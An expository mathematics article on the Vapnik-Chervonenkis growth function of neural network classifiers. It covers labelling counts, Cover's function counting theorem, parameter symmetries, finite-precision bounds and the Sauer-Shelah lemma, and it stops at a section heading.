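# Counting the functions a neural network can compute on a finite set: the Vapnik-Chervonenkis growth function and its consequences for accuracy

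## What is counted, and what is the growth function?

The growth function of a family of classifiers is the largest number of different ways the family can divide m points into two classes. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis introduced it in a three-page note, *The uniform convergence of frequencies of the appearance of events to their probabilities* (1968), and published their proofs in *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities* (1971). They wanted to know when observed frequencies come close to true probabilities for a whole class of events at once. Bottou (2013) points out in *In hindsight* that the 1968 note already gave the construction of learning algorithms as a reason for asking.

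The weights of a neural network are real numbers, so the network has infinitely many possible settings, and counting them does not measure how much it can do. The growth function instead counts the different results that a network with a yes/no output can produce on a finite set of inputs, and there are only finitely many of these.

### A network as a family of functions

A neural network is a function with adjustable constants. It takes d real numbers as input, for example the brightness values of an image, and passes them through units. Each unit forms a weighted sum of the values it receives, adds a constant called a bias, and applies a fixed rule to the total. A threshold unit outputs +1 if the total is at least zero and −1 otherwise. A ReLU (rectified linear unit), the most common kind in current networks, outputs the total when it is positive and zero otherwise. The designer fixes the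 architecture, which consists of the number of units, the rule each one applies and how they connect. Training then sets the weights and biases.

In *Neural Network Learning*, Anthony and Bartlett (1999) describe a network as a machine with many possible states. A state is one complete choice of weights and biases, and each state determines one function from inputs to outputs. The family H is the set of all these functions for a fixed architecture. A single threshold unit with d inputs has d weights and one bias, so its state space has d + 1 dimensions. Its family contains every classifier that divides the input space along a flat boundary and labels one side +1 and the other −1, as well as the two classifiers that give every input the same label.

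A binary classifier is a function with two possible outputs. One of Anthony and Bartlett's examples is a security system that decides whether a face belongs to a legitimate user or an impostor. They write the outputs as 0 and 1, but writing them as −1 and +1 makes the geometry simpler and leaves every count unchanged.

### The domain and the cube of labellings

We compare classifiers only on a finite set X of m different inputs, x₁ to x_m, called the domain. Kůrková and Sanguineti (2025), in *Networks with Finite VC Dimension*, justify this restriction on the grounds that the inputs of a real application belong to some large finite set. They also expect m to be much larger than d, the number of entries in each input, as when a million records have fifty entries each.

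A labelling assigns −1 or +1 to each of the m points of the domain, so there are 2^m labellings. The m labels, taken in order, are the coordinates of a point in m-dimensional space, and the 2^m points obtained this way are the corners of a cube. When m = 3, this is an ordinary cube with eight corners, and the corner (+1, +1, −1) represents the labelling that puts x₁ and x₂ in one class and x₃ in the other. An edge joins two labellings that differ at exactly one point of the domain, and the shortest path along edges between two corners has as many steps as there are points of the domain on which their labellings disagree. For a domain of 1,000 points, the cube has about 10^301 corners.

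Every classifier in H corresponds to one corner, the list of labels it gives to x₁, …, x_m. Different classifiers often correspond to the same corner, because they may differ only at inputs outside the domain. The count N is the number of distinct corners, and therefore of distinct labellings, that H produces on X. It is at most 2^m, however many weights the network has.

Vapnik and Chervonenkis called N the "index" of a system of events with respect to a sample. They worked with subsets, where later writers use classifiers. A subset corresponds to the classifier that gives +1 to its members and −1 to everything else. Many textbooks call the labellings that a family produces "dichotomies".

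### From the count to the growth function

The count depends on where the m points lie. For example, a threshold unit with two inputs divides the plane with a straight line. If three points form a triangle, a line can cut off any one of them or none, and swapping the two sides gives the other four labellings, so N = 8. If the three points lie in a row, no line can separate the middle one from both of its neighbours, so two labellings are impossible and N = 6.

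For four points, Bloch, Davenport and Romberg (2024) go through the arrangements in their lecture notes at Georgia Tech. They find 14 labellings out of 16 when no three of the points lie in a row, and 12 when exactly three do. When all four lie in a row the count is 8. (The notes give 10 for this last case, which is a slip: along a row the labels can change at most once, and only eight labellings of four points satisfy that.)

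The growth function removes the dependence on position by taking the most favourable arrangement:

Π_H(m) = the largest value of N over all domains X with m points.

For straight lines in the plane, Π_H(3) = 8 and Π_H(4) = 14. The growth function depends only on the family and the number of points m, whereas the count N also depends on how the particular points are arranged. We can therefore compute the growth function before seeing any data, but N may be far below Π_H(m) for the data at hand.

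The growth function is a maximum over all arrangements of the points, so its lower and upper bounds need different kinds of proof, as Seldin (2026) stresses in *Machine Learning: The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*. A single arrangement of four points with 14 labellings proves that Π_H(4) is at least 14. Proving that it is at most 14 requires showing that no arrangement of four points has more than 14 labellings.

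A family shatters a set of m points if it produces every possible labelling of them, that is, if N = 2^m. The Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimension, or VC dimension, is the size v of the largest set that the family shatters, and it is infinite if there is no largest. Equivalently, v is the largest m for which Π_H(m) = 2^m. The family need not shatter every set of size v. For example, straight lines in the plane have v = 3 because they shatter the corners of a triangle, though not three points in a row, and they shatter no set of four points. A family that shatters a set also shatters every subset of it, so once the growth function falls below 2^m, it stays below for every larger m. If v is finite, the growth function is bounded by a polynomial in m.

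The VC dimension came after the growth function. According to Bottou, the 1968 note defined the growth function and evaluated it for three simple families, including the half-spaces that correspond to linear classifiers, but did not spell out the dimension. The idea appears in the 1971 paper, whose polynomial bound involves the first sample size at which the growth function drops below its maximum. Anthony and Bartlett tentatively trace the name to a 1987 paper by David Haussler and Emo Welzl.

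### Two families on a line

When the inputs are single numbers, the labellings are few enough to write down. Each labelling is a string of signs, one for each of the m points in increasing order.

Consider first a threshold unit with one input. It switches at some point of the line, and the sign of its weight determines which side receives +1. On three points it produces

+++, −−−, +−−, ++−, −++, −−+.

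The two missing strings are +−+ and −+−, each of which would need two switches. For m points, a single switch can fall in any of the m − 1 gaps between neighbouring points, in either direction, which gives 2(m − 1) labellings. The two constant labellings bring the total to 2m. This argument uses only the order of the points, so the count is the same for every domain of m points on the line, and Π_H(m) = 2m. This equals 2^m for m = 1 and m = 2. For m = 3 it is 6, which is less than 2^3 = 8, so H shatters two points but not three, and v = 2.

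If +1 must always lie to the right of the switch, the number of points to the left of the switch determines the labelling. That number can be anything from 0 to m, so there are m + 1 labellings. Vapnik and Chervonenkis used the mirror image of this family as their first example. The family shatters a single point but no pair, since it can never label the left point +1 and the right point −1.

The second family consists of intervals: +1 inside, −1 outside. On three points it produces

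−−−, +−−, −+−, −−+, ++−, −++, +++.

Only +−+ is missing, because an interval that contains the two outer points also contains the middle one. For general m, an end of the interval can fall in m + 1 places: the m − 1 gaps between neighbouring points and the two stretches beyond the outermost points. Each choice of two different places gives a different labelling with at least one +1, and there are m(m + 1)/2 such choices. An interval that contains none of the points adds the labelling with −1 everywhere. The growth function is therefore 1 + m(m + 1)/2. It equals 2^m for m = 1 and m = 2, but at m = 3 it is 7 rather than 8, so v = 2 here too.

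| Points m | All labellings, 2^m | Threshold, one direction | Threshold, either direction | Intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| 4 | 16 | 5 | 8 | 11 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 11 | 20 | 56 |
| 100 | about 1.3 × 10^30 | 101 | 200 | 5,051 |

Anthony and Bartlett call the VC dimension a "single-integer summary" of the growth function, and the last two columns show how much it can leave out. Both families have v = 2, yet on 100 points the intervals produce about 25 times as many labellings as the other family. Both counts are tiny compared with the 2^100 possible labellings.

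A small network can also compute interval classifiers. One threshold unit outputs +1 to the right of a point a, another outputs +1 to the left of a point b, and an output unit adds the two values and subtracts 1. The result is positive only between a and b. If training can also change the weights and bias of the output unit, the family also includes the reversed classifiers, with −1 inside the interval and +1 outside. These produce the missing string +−+, so the enlarged family shatters three points. It does not shatter four, because the string +−+− switches sign three times and two first-layer units allow at most two switches.

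For both families on the line, the count depends only on the size of the domain. For some families in the plane, it also depends on where the points lie and can be far below the growth function. Let H consist of all classifiers whose +1 region is convex, meaning that it contains the whole segment between any two of its points. Abu-Mostafa, in lecture slides from Caltech, places the m points on a circle. For any labelling, the polygon whose corners are the +1 points is convex and contains none of the other points, so H shatters the set. This works for every m, so the VC dimension is infinite. If the m points lie on a straight line instead, a convex region meets the line in an interval, so the count is only 1 + m(m + 1)/2. With 100 points, the growth function is about 1.3 × 10^30, while the count on the line is 5,051.

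### Error rate

To relate the count to accuracy, we also need a measure of error. Let f be a target labelling of the domain, the one a network is supposed to reproduce. If a classifier h disagrees with f on k of the m points, its error rate is k/m.

Kůrková and Sanguineti measure error as a squared distance instead. They treat f and h as vectors with m coordinates, each equal to −1 or +1. Every such vector has length √m. Dividing both vectors by this length puts them on a sphere of radius 1, and the squared distance between them is then

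(1/m) × the sum over all points of (f(xᵢ) − h(xᵢ))².

Each point where f and h disagree adds 4 to the sum, because the labels differ by 2, and each point where they agree adds 0. With k disagreements, the squared distance is 4k/m, which is four times the error rate. A value of 0 means a perfect match, and 4 means every label is wrong. A value of 2, which is central to their results, means an error rate of 50%, the average result of tossing a coin at each point. The two vectors are then at right angles. A difference of 0.1 on their scale is 2.5 percentage points of error.

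Reversing every output of a classifier turns an error rate of 70% into one of 30%. In a network that ends in a threshold unit, changing the signs of that unit's weights and bias reverses every output, though the bias needs a small adjustment first if any input gives a sum of exactly zero. The best classifier in such a family therefore has an error rate of at most 50% for any target labelling, and the remaining question is how far below 50% it can get.

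For approximation, the count limits how many of the 2^m possible targets the family can match to within a given error rate, because only a limited number of labellings are close to each of the N that the family produces. For generalisation, the growth function limits how far the training error (the error rate on n sampled examples) is likely to be from the true error (the expected error rate under the distribution they were drawn from), for all classifiers in the family at once.

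## Why do infinitely many weight settings give only finitely many functions?

A domain of m points has only 2^m labellings, so the number N of functions a network can compute on it is finite, however many weight settings the network has. For a threshold unit on a large domain, N is also far below 2^m. We can see why by holding the data fixed and varying the weights.

### Cells in weight space

A threshold unit with d inputs has weights w₁, …, w_d and a bias, written here as w₀. One setting of these d + 1 numbers is a point in a space of d + 1 dimensions, called weight space. The unit gives an input with entries u₁, …, u_d the label +1 if

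w₀ + w₁u₁ + … + w_d u_d ≥ 0.

When the weights are fixed and the input varies, the inputs with a total of zero form the flat boundary between the two classes. The total is also linear in the weights, so when the input is fixed at one data point and the weights vary, the settings with a total of zero form a hyperplane, a flat surface with one dimension fewer than weight space, that passes through the origin. Settings on one side give the data point the label +1, and settings on the other side give it −1.

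The m points of the domain therefore produce m hyperplanes, which divide weight space into cells. All settings inside a cell give the same labelling. Any two cells lie on opposite sides of at least one hyperplane, so their labellings differ on at least one point. A setting that lies exactly on a hyperplane gives no new labelling, because a tiny increase in the bias moves it into a cell without changing any label. For a single threshold unit, the count N is therefore the number of cells.

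With one input and data points at 1, 2 and 3, weight space is a plane and the hyperplanes are three lines through the origin. They cut the plane into six wedges. A walk around the origin passes through the labellings

+++, −++, −−+, −−−, +−−, ++−

and returns to +++. Each crossing flips one label. On the cube of labellings, the walk follows the edges and visits six of the eight corners.

Multiplying all the weights and the bias by the same positive number does not change the sign of any total. Each cell is therefore a cone that extends from the origin to infinity. Changing the sign of all the weights and the bias leads to the opposite cone, where every label is reversed.

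### Adding one hyperplane at a time

Let D = d + 1 be the dimension of weight space, and let R(m, D) be the number of cells into which m hyperplanes through the origin divide it. Assume that the hyperplanes are in general position. For data points in the plane, this means that no three lie on a line. In d dimensions, no d + 1 points lie on a common hyperplane, and no smaller group of k + 1 points lies in a common flat of dimension k − 1.

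Now add one more hyperplane. It is itself a space of D − 1 dimensions, and the m earlier hyperplanes cut it into R(m, D − 1) pieces. Each piece lies inside one old cell and splits that cell in two. The number of cells therefore grows by the number of pieces:

R(m + 1, D) = R(m, D) + R(m, D − 1).

A single hyperplane makes two cells, so R(1, D) = 2. On a line, every "hyperplane" is the origin, so R(m, 1) = 2 for every m. These values determine the rest of the table below, because each entry from the second row and second column onwards is the sum of the entry directly above it and the entry diagonally above it to the left.

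| Points m | D = 1 | D = 2 (one input) | D = 3 (two inputs) | D = 4 (three inputs) | All labellings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 4 | 2 | 8 | 14 | 16 | 16 |
| 5 | 2 | 10 | 22 | 30 | 32 |
| 6 | 2 | 12 | 32 | 52 | 64 |

Write C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k things out of n. These numbers follow the same addition rule in Pascal's triangle, C(n + 1, k) = C(n, k) + C(n, k − 1), and the solution of the recursion is a sum of them:

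R(m, d + 1) = 2 × the sum of C(m − 1, k) over k from 0 to d.

If the points are not in general position, the new hyperplane meets fewer cells, so the number is smaller. The formula is therefore the growth function Π_H(m) of a threshold unit with d inputs and a bias.

*Geometrical Probability and Random Points on a Hypersphere* (Cover and Efron, 1967) credits Jakob Steiner with the two- and three-dimensional cases of the result, in 1826, and Ludwig Schläfli with the general case, later in the century. *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units* (Cover, 1964) added a proof that works with labellings instead of cells, and *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)* (Orhan, 2014) sets it out step by step. If the unit can produce a labelling of m points, that labelling extends to a new point in at least one way. It extends in both ways exactly when some boundary that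 gives the old points this labelling also passes through the new one, since a slight shift then puts the new point on either side. Requiring the boundary to pass through a given point uses up one of the D degrees of freedom, so R(m, D − 1) labellings extend in both ways.

The second proof also gives the share of labellings of m points that leave the label of a new point open, which is R(m, D − 1)/R(m, D). For points in the plane, this share is 8 out of 14 for m = 4 and 200 out of 9,902, or about 2%, for m = 100.

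For two inputs the formula simplifies to m² − m + 2, so on 100 points in the plane a threshold unit produces at most 9,902 of the roughly 1.3 × 10^30 possible labellings. For a million records with fifty entries each, it produces at most about 10^236 out of about 10^301,030. Kůrková and Sanguineti (2017), in *Probabilistic lower bounds for approximation by shallow perceptron networks*, use the simpler upper bound 2m^d/d!, which holds when m is larger than d. For 100 points in the plane it gives 10,000.

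The unit produces exactly half of all labellings when m = 2D, as the table shows for six points and two inputs. Cover concluded that a threshold unit has a natural capacity of two random patterns per adjustable weight, which agreed with earlier experiments by other researchers.

The cells also have few walls. Each hyperplane contains R(m − 1, D − 1) pieces, and each piece is a wall between two cells, so the average number of walls per cell is 2m × R(m − 1, D − 1)/R(m, D). Cover and Efron showed that this average rises towards 2(D − 1), which is 2d, as the number of points grows. For 100 points in the plane, it is just under four. In a typical labelling, the unit can therefore flip the label of any one of about four points without changing the other 99 labels.

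### The two missing labellings of a square

Let the domain be the corners (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) of a square. No three of them lie on a line, so the count is 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14. Two of the 14 labellings are constant, eight separate one corner from the other three, and four separate one side of the square from the opposite side.

The two missing labellings put diagonally opposite corners in the same class. One is XOR, or "exclusive or", which gives +1 to the inputs with exactly one entry equal to 1. The other is its negation. At (1, 0) and (0, 1) the unit's totals are w₀ + w₁ and w₀ + w₂. At (0, 0) and (1, 1) they are w₀ and w₀ + w₁ + w₂. XOR would require the first pair to have a sum of at least zero and the second pair to have a negative sum, which is impossible because both sums equal 2w₀ + w₁ + w₂. The same argument rules out the negation.

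Any four points in the plane have a similar relation. Each point corresponds to a vector with three entries, a 1 followed by its two coordinates, and four vectors in three dimensions are always linearly dependent. The dependence rules out one pattern of signs and its reverse. If three of the points lie on a line, the dependence involves only those three and rules out two of their labellings. The fourth point can have either label, so four labellings are ruled out and 12 of the 16 remain.

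Adding an input can remove the dependence. Cover pointed out that the count applies to any family of boundaries that is linear in its adjustable constants, with D equal to the number of constants. If the unit also receives the product u₁u₂ of the two entries, D = 4, the four vectors for the corners of the square are now independent, and the unit produces all 16 labellings, including XOR. Circles also have four adjustable constants, but they do not produce XOR on the square because all four corners lie on one circle, which is again a special position.

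### Data in special positions

Häberle and Bölcskei (2026), in *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures*, prove lower and upper bounds on the count for points in special positions. Put a 1 in front of each data point's coordinates, as before. Let r be the dimension of the space these vectors span, and let s be the largest number such that every group of s vectors is linearly independent. If s = r, the count is exactly R(m, r). If s < r, the count lies strictly between R(m, s) and R(m, r). For example, four points in the plane with exactly three on a line have s = 2 and r = 3, which gives bounds of 8 and 14. The actual count is 12.

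The drop can be very large. Baldi and Vershynin (2019) note in *The Capacity of Feedforward Neural Networks* that a threshold unit produces at least 2m labellings on every domain of m points, and exactly 2m if the points lie on a line. A million records with fifty entries each would have two million labellings if they lay on a line, instead of about 10^236. If the data lie in a flat subspace of q dimensions and have no further coincidences, the formula holds with q in place of d.

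Häberle and Bölcskei argue that real data are usually not in general position because they tend to concentrate on low-dimensional sets. Curvature weakens this effect. Points on a circle lie on a one-dimensional curve, but no three of them are on a line, so the unit produces as many labellings as it does for points scattered over the plane. Cover showed that random points are in general position with probability 1 if no separating surface has positive probability. A little continuous measurement noise in every entry therefore restores the full count, although some of the new cells may be very thin.

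### Different weights, same labels

For a single threshold unit, each labelling corresponds to exactly one cell. In a network with hidden units (units between the input and the output), the cell boundaries can be curved, and many separate cells can give the same labelling. Four kinds of change in the weights leave the labels of the domain unchanged.

The simplest way to change the weights without changing the function is to permute the hidden units of a layer, moving each unit's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights together. The next layer then adds up the same values in a different order. A layer of ten different units has 10! = 3,628,800 such arrangements.

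Some units also allow sign flips. The activation function tanh, a smooth curve that rises from −1 to +1, satisfies tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), so changing the signs of a tanh unit's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights does not change the network's output. The same holds for a threshold unit with outputs −1 and +1, except at inputs where its total is exactly zero. Ten tanh units allow 2^10 combinations of flips. Combined with the permutations, these give about 3.7 billion equivalent settings.

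ReLU units allow rescaling but not sign flips. Doubling a unit's incoming weights and bias doubles its output, and halving its outgoing weights cancels the change. Any positive factor works, so each hidden unit adds a continuous direction in weight space along which the function stays the same. Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, prove that rescaling accounts for the whole loss of dimension in nearly all architectures. If the input and every hidden layer have a width of at least two, the number of independent directions in which the function can change is the number of weights and biases minus the number of hidden units. A network with two inputs, ten hidden ReLU units and one output has 41 weights and biases, so it has 31 such directions.

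Permutations, sign flips and rescaling preserve the output at every possible input, whereas movement inside a cell preserves only the labels of the points in the domain. From any setting in the interior of a cell, the weights can move a small distance in every direction without changing those labels. For example, a threshold unit that separates data points at 1 and 2 can switch at 1.2 or at 1.7. Both data points keep their labels, but an input of 1.5 changes its label. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, make a similar distinction between symmetries that hold for all inputs and "data-dependent" ones that hold only for a given batch.

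### When the function determines the weights

On an infinite domain, it may be impossible to vary the weights without changing the function, except by multiplying them all by a positive factor. As more and more data points fill the input space of a threshold unit, their hyperplanes divide weight space more finely, and a cell with a non-constant labelling shrinks towards a single ray. In the limit, the number of functions is infinite, since every position of the boundary gives a different one.

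Several theorems establish the same kind of uniqueness for networks with real-valued outputs. Héctor Sussmann proved in 1992 that two tanh networks with one hidden layer and no superfluous units compute the same function only if permutations and sign flips turn one into the other. In *Functionally Equivalent Feedforward Neural Networks* (1994), Kůrková and Kainen characterised the equivalent weight settings of one-hidden-layer networks for a much more general class of activation functions. In *For Neural Networks, Function Determines Form* (1993), Albertini and Sontag proved uniqueness for continuous-time feedback networks, whose outputs feed back into their units.

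All these theorems need conditions that exclude degenerate networks. If two hidden units have the same incoming weights and bias, for example, only the sum of their outgoing weights affects the output, so the function doesn't determine each outgoing weight. *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net from Its Output* (Fefferman and Markel, 1993) treats tanh networks with several layers. It requires the biases in a layer to be nonzero and to differ in absolute value, and it excludes weights that are zero or whose ratios are certain simple fractions. Weights chosen at random from a continuous distribution meet these conditions with probability 1.

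Two weight settings of a ReLU network can give the same function even when neither permutation nor rescaling connects them. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a single unit with weight 0, whose output is zero everywhere whether its bias is 0 or −1. Grillo and Montúfar show that for nearly every architecture there is an open region of weight space where the function determines the weights up to permutation and rescaling. But they also construct an open region where it does not, even though no smaller version of the network could compute the same function. Researchers have classified all the symmetries of ReLU networks with one hidden layer, but according to *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026), no general description is known for deeper networks.

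*Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) lists several methods that reconstruct the weights of an unknown ReLU network, up to permutation and rescaling, from its outputs on chosen inputs. These methods search for the inputs at which individual units switch on or off. The labels on a fixed finite domain identify a cell at best, so they do not contain enough information for this. Kůrková and Sanguineti likewise note that the function often determines the weights up to permutations and sign flips on an infinite domain, whereas the representation is highly redundant on a finite one.

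### Weights with a limited number of bits

Computers store each weight in a finite number of bits, which is a second reason the number of functions is finite. If a network has W weights and biases of b bits each, it has at most 2^(bW) different settings, so it can compute at most 2^(bW) functions. This bound holds on any domain, even an infinite one, and for any type of unit and number of layers.

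This limit does not depend on the size of the domain, whereas the geometric count increases with m. Both are upper bounds on N, so the smaller one is more informative. For a threshold unit with two inputs, W = 3, and the two bounds are 2^(3b) and m² − m + 2.

| Bits per weight, b | Settings, 2^(3b) | Precision gives the smaller bound from |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4,096 | 65 points |
| 8 | 16,777,216 | 4,097 points |
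| 16 | about 2.8 × 10^14 | about 16.8 million points |
| 32 | about 7.9 × 10^28 | about 2.8 × 10^14 points |

Limited precision gives the smaller bound for coarse weights and large domains. In general, 2^(bW) is the smaller bound when b is less than the base-2 logarithm of the geometric count divided by W. For the million records with fifty entries, the geometric count is about 2^783 and the unit has 51 weights including the bias, so this threshold is about 15.4 bits per weight. With 16-bit weights there are 2^816 settings, several billion times the geometric count, while with 8-bit weights there are only 2^408, far fewer than that count.

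Baldi and Vershynin call the base-2 logarithm of N the network's capacity, C, and interpret this ratio, C/W, as the most bits the network can store per weight on average. The limit holds even if the weights have infinite precision, because settings that compute the same function cannot be told apart by the network's outputs.

We can also count settings to find how much precision some tasks require. Suppose a threshold unit has n inputs that are each 0 or 1, so its domain has 2^n points. Baldi and Vershynin quote a known result that the unit's capacity on this domain is between n(n − 1)/2 and n² bits, and close to n² for large n. With 100 inputs, the capacity is at least 4,950 bits, so a unit with exact weights can produce at least 2^4,950 labellings. A unit with 101 weights of 16 bits each has only 2^1,616 settings, so it cannot produce them all. Doing so would take at least 50 bits per weight.

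The number 2^(bW) is usually larger than the number of different functions. Permuting ten different hidden units still gives 3,628,800 stored settings for one function. Some rescalings also leave the function unchanged. In the usual floating-point formats, doubling a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights causes no rounding error, as long as no number leaves the format's normal range.

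## When does the count grow polynomially, and when does it stay at 2^m?

The growth function can behave in only two ways. If a family has infinite VC dimension, its growth function is 2^m for every m. If the VC dimension is a finite number v, a polynomial of degree v bounds the growth function from m = v onwards. This bound is the Sauer-Shelah lemma:

Π_H(m) ≤ C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, v).

The lemma holds for every family of classifiers, whether or not a network produces them.

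### The lemma and its proof

Several people found the lemma independently. Vapnik and Chervonenkis needed it for statistics and published a proof in 1971. In 1972 Norbert Sauer published it as a result about systems of sets, and Saharon Shelah published it as a tool for mathematical logic, also crediting Micha Perles. Vapnik and Chervonenkis proved a slightly weaker version, in which the sum runs one term further, up to C(m, v + 1). For straight lines in the plane and 100 points, the extra term raises the bound from 166,751 to about 4.1 million.

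A short proof uses the stronger statement that any set F of labellings shatters at least as many subsets of the domain as F has members. These subsets include the empty set, which a single labelling is enough to shatter. In *A Sauer–Shelah–Perles Lemma for Lattices*, Cambie, Chornomaz and colleagues (2018) attribute the statement to Alain Pajor and to Ron Aharoni and Ron Holzman.

The proof is by induction on the size of F. If F has one member, it shatters the empty subset, so the statement holds. If F has more, choose a point x on which two members disagree. Let F₊ be the labellings in F that give x the label +1, and F₋ those that give it −1. Both are smaller than F, so by induction F₊ shatters at least |F₊| subsets and F₋ shatters at least |F₋|. None of these subsets contains x, because the members of each set agree at x.

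Let S be one of these subsets. If only one of F₊ and F₋ shatters S, we have counted S once, and F shatters it too. If both shatter S, we have counted it twice, but then every labelling of S occurs in F both with +1 at x and with −1 at x, so F shatters two subsets, S and S ∪ {x}. F therefore shatters at least |F₊| + |F₋| subsets, which is the size of F.

If a family produces N labellings of the domain, it shatters at least N subsets. If its VC dimension is v, none of those subsets has more than v points, and there are only C(m, 0) + … + C(m, v) subsets that small. So N is at most this sum, which proves the lemma.

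For example, intervals produce seven labellings of three points on a line. They also shatter exactly seven subsets, namely the empty subset, the three single points and the three pairs. A threshold unit that can switch in either direction shatters the same seven subsets but produces only six labellings.

Vapnik and Chervonenkis proved their version by removing one point from the domain and counting the labellings of the remaining points that extend to it in both ways, as Cover did for threshold units. *VC-Dimension vs Degree* (2025) gives a linear algebra proof. It treats the N labellings as corners of the cube and shows that a nonzero polynomial of degree less than m − v cannot vanish at all the other 2^m − N corners. So 2^m − N is at least the dimension of the space of such polynomials, which is equivalent to the lemma.

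The sum has a simpler upper bound when m is at least v and v is at least 1. Multiply it by (v/m)^v. Since v/m is at most 1, each term C(m, i)(v/m)^v is at most C(m, i)(v/m)^i. By the binomial theorem these larger terms add up to at most (1 + v/m)^m, which is less than e^v. Dividing by (v/m)^v gives

Π_H(m) ≤ (em/v)^v.

### No growth rates in between

The lemma rules out every growth rate between polynomial and 2^m. Cambie and colleagues give the example of 2^((log m)²), which eventually exceeds every polynomial but stays far below 2^m, so no family has a growth function proportional to it.

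The lemma's bound falls below 2^m gradually at first as m grows past v. At m = 2v + 1 it still allows exactly half of all labellings. With v = 10, for example, it allows all 1,024 labellings of 10 points and half of the roughly two million labellings of 21 points. For 100 points it allows about 1.9 × 10^13 out of 1.3 × 10^30. The lemma therefore barely restricts a network whose VC dimension is close to the size of the domain, and doesn't restrict it at all if the VC dimension is larger.

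### What the lemma loses

Straight lines in the plane have v = 3, so the lemma bounds their growth function by a polynomial of degree 3. The exact growth function is m² − m + 2, which has degree 2.

| Points m | True maximum | Lemma | (em/3)³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 92 | 176 | about 744 |
| 100 | 9,902 | 166,751 | about 744,000 |
| 1,000 | 999,002 | 166,667,501 | about 744 million |

For a threshold unit with any number of inputs, the lemma overstates the growth function by a factor of about m/(2v) when m is large. For a million records with fifty entries each, this factor is nearly 10,000: the bound is about 10^240, while the growth function is about 10^236. The overstatement has little effect on capacity and the bounds on generalisation because they depend on the logarithm of the count, which rises only from about 783 to 797 in base 2.

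The lemma's bound is the best possible given only v, because some families attain it exactly. Intervals on a line attain it with v = 2, as does a threshold unit with two inputs and a bias fixed at −1. Vapnik and Chervonenkis worked out the fixed-bias case for any number of inputs. The two-input unit produces up to 1 + m + C(m, 2) labellings of m points, or 5,051 for 100 points. Letting its bias vary raises v from 2 to 3 but only about doubles the count.

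A sharper bound needs more information about the family. *On sample complexity of neural networks* (Usvyatsov, 2019) uses the VC density, which is the infimum of the exponents q for which Π_H(m) is at most a constant times m^q. For lines in the plane, the VC density is 2. It never exceeds the VC dimension, and for some families it is not a whole number. *Strategic PAC Learnability via Geometric Definability* (Filmus, Moran and colleagues, 2026) also bounds the growth function directly, because the lemma is loose for several of the families it studies.

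### One parameter, infinite VC dimension

The VC dimension of a threshold unit with d inputs is d + 1, the same as its number of weights including the bias. However, a class with few parameters can still have a large count. For example, one family of classifiers on the line gives x the label +1 if sin(ax) is positive and −1 otherwise. This family has a single parameter, a, and its VC dimension is infinite.

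The sign of sin(ax) can match any labelling of the points 1, 2, 4, …, 2^(m−1) if a is chosen as follows. Write 0 for each +1 and 1 for each −1, add a final 1, and read the result as the binary digits of a fraction γ between 0 and 1. Let a = 2πγ, so that the angle ax at x = 1 is the fraction γ of a full turn. The sine is positive during the first half of a turn and negative during the second, so the first digit of γ determines the label of the point 1. Doubling x shifts the digits one place to the left, and whole turns do not affect the sine, so the second digit determines the label of the point 2, the third that of the point 4, and so on. The final 1 ensures that the sine is never zero at these points.

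For the points 1, 2 and 4 and the labelling +−+, the digits are 0101 and γ = 5/16, so a is 112.5 degrees. The angles at the three points are 112.5, 225 and 450 degrees, and their sines are positive, negative and positive. *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) uses points of the same kind to show that a square wave has infinite VC dimension.

The parameter a has to store one bit for each point. If a has only 16 bits, the family has at most 65,536 members and shatters at most 16 points, so the infinite VC dimension depends on unlimited precision.

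The count also depends on the choice of points. Yarotsky (2023), in *Structure of universal formulas*, shows that functions of the form c·sin(ωx) cannot shatter five evenly spaced points, because they cannot produce the labelling +++−+. For a fixed ω, the function's values at the two neighbours of any middle point add up to the same multiple of its value at that point. The first three labels require this multiple to be positive, and the last three require it to be negative.

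On the points 1, 2, …, 100 there are at most 12,176 labellings, while the growth function at m = 100 is 2^100, or about 1.3 × 10^30. Adding 2π to a leaves every label on these points unchanged, so we only need to consider 0 ≤ a < 2π. In that range, a label can change only where ka is a multiple of π for some k from 1 to 100. This happens at 6,088 values of a, which have 6,088 gaps between them, and each value and each gap gives one labelling.

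The VC dimension is infinite because the sine can oscillate any number of times. Yarotsky points out that it becomes finite if the sine's argument stays within a fixed bounded interval.

### Smooth units with the same defect

The count can stay at 2^m even when the activation function does not look like a wave. Eduardo Sontag constructed a smooth, increasing activation function with which a network of only two units can, given large enough weights, compute every yes/no function of n binary inputs, for any n, and so shatter the set of all 2^n input vectors.

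Anthony and Bartlett's textbook has an explicit example, which adds a small ripple to the standard sigmoid (the S-shaped curve 1/(1 + e^(−z)) that rises from 0 to 1):

s(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) + c·z³·e^(−z²)·sin z.

If c is positive and small enough, s still increases smoothly from 0 to 1, and its graph is hard to distinguish from that of the standard sigmoid. Consider a network that feeds a single input x into two such units with weights a and −a, adds their outputs and subtracts 1. The standard sigmoid's values at z and −z add up to 1, so subtracting 1 cancels them. The ripple has the same value at z and −z, so the output is twice the ripple. When ax is positive, this output has the same sign as sin(ax), so the network has infinite VC dimension.

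This example needs even more precision than the sine. At z = 100 the factor e^(−z²) is about 10^(−4,343), far below the smallest positive number that the usual 64-bit format can store. Mathematically, the example still shows that a smooth, bounded, increasing activation function can give a network infinite VC dimension. Networks of standard sigmoids do have finite VC dimension, which Angus Macintyre and Sontag proved in 1993 using a result from mathematical logic.

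### A condition that covers most feedforward networks

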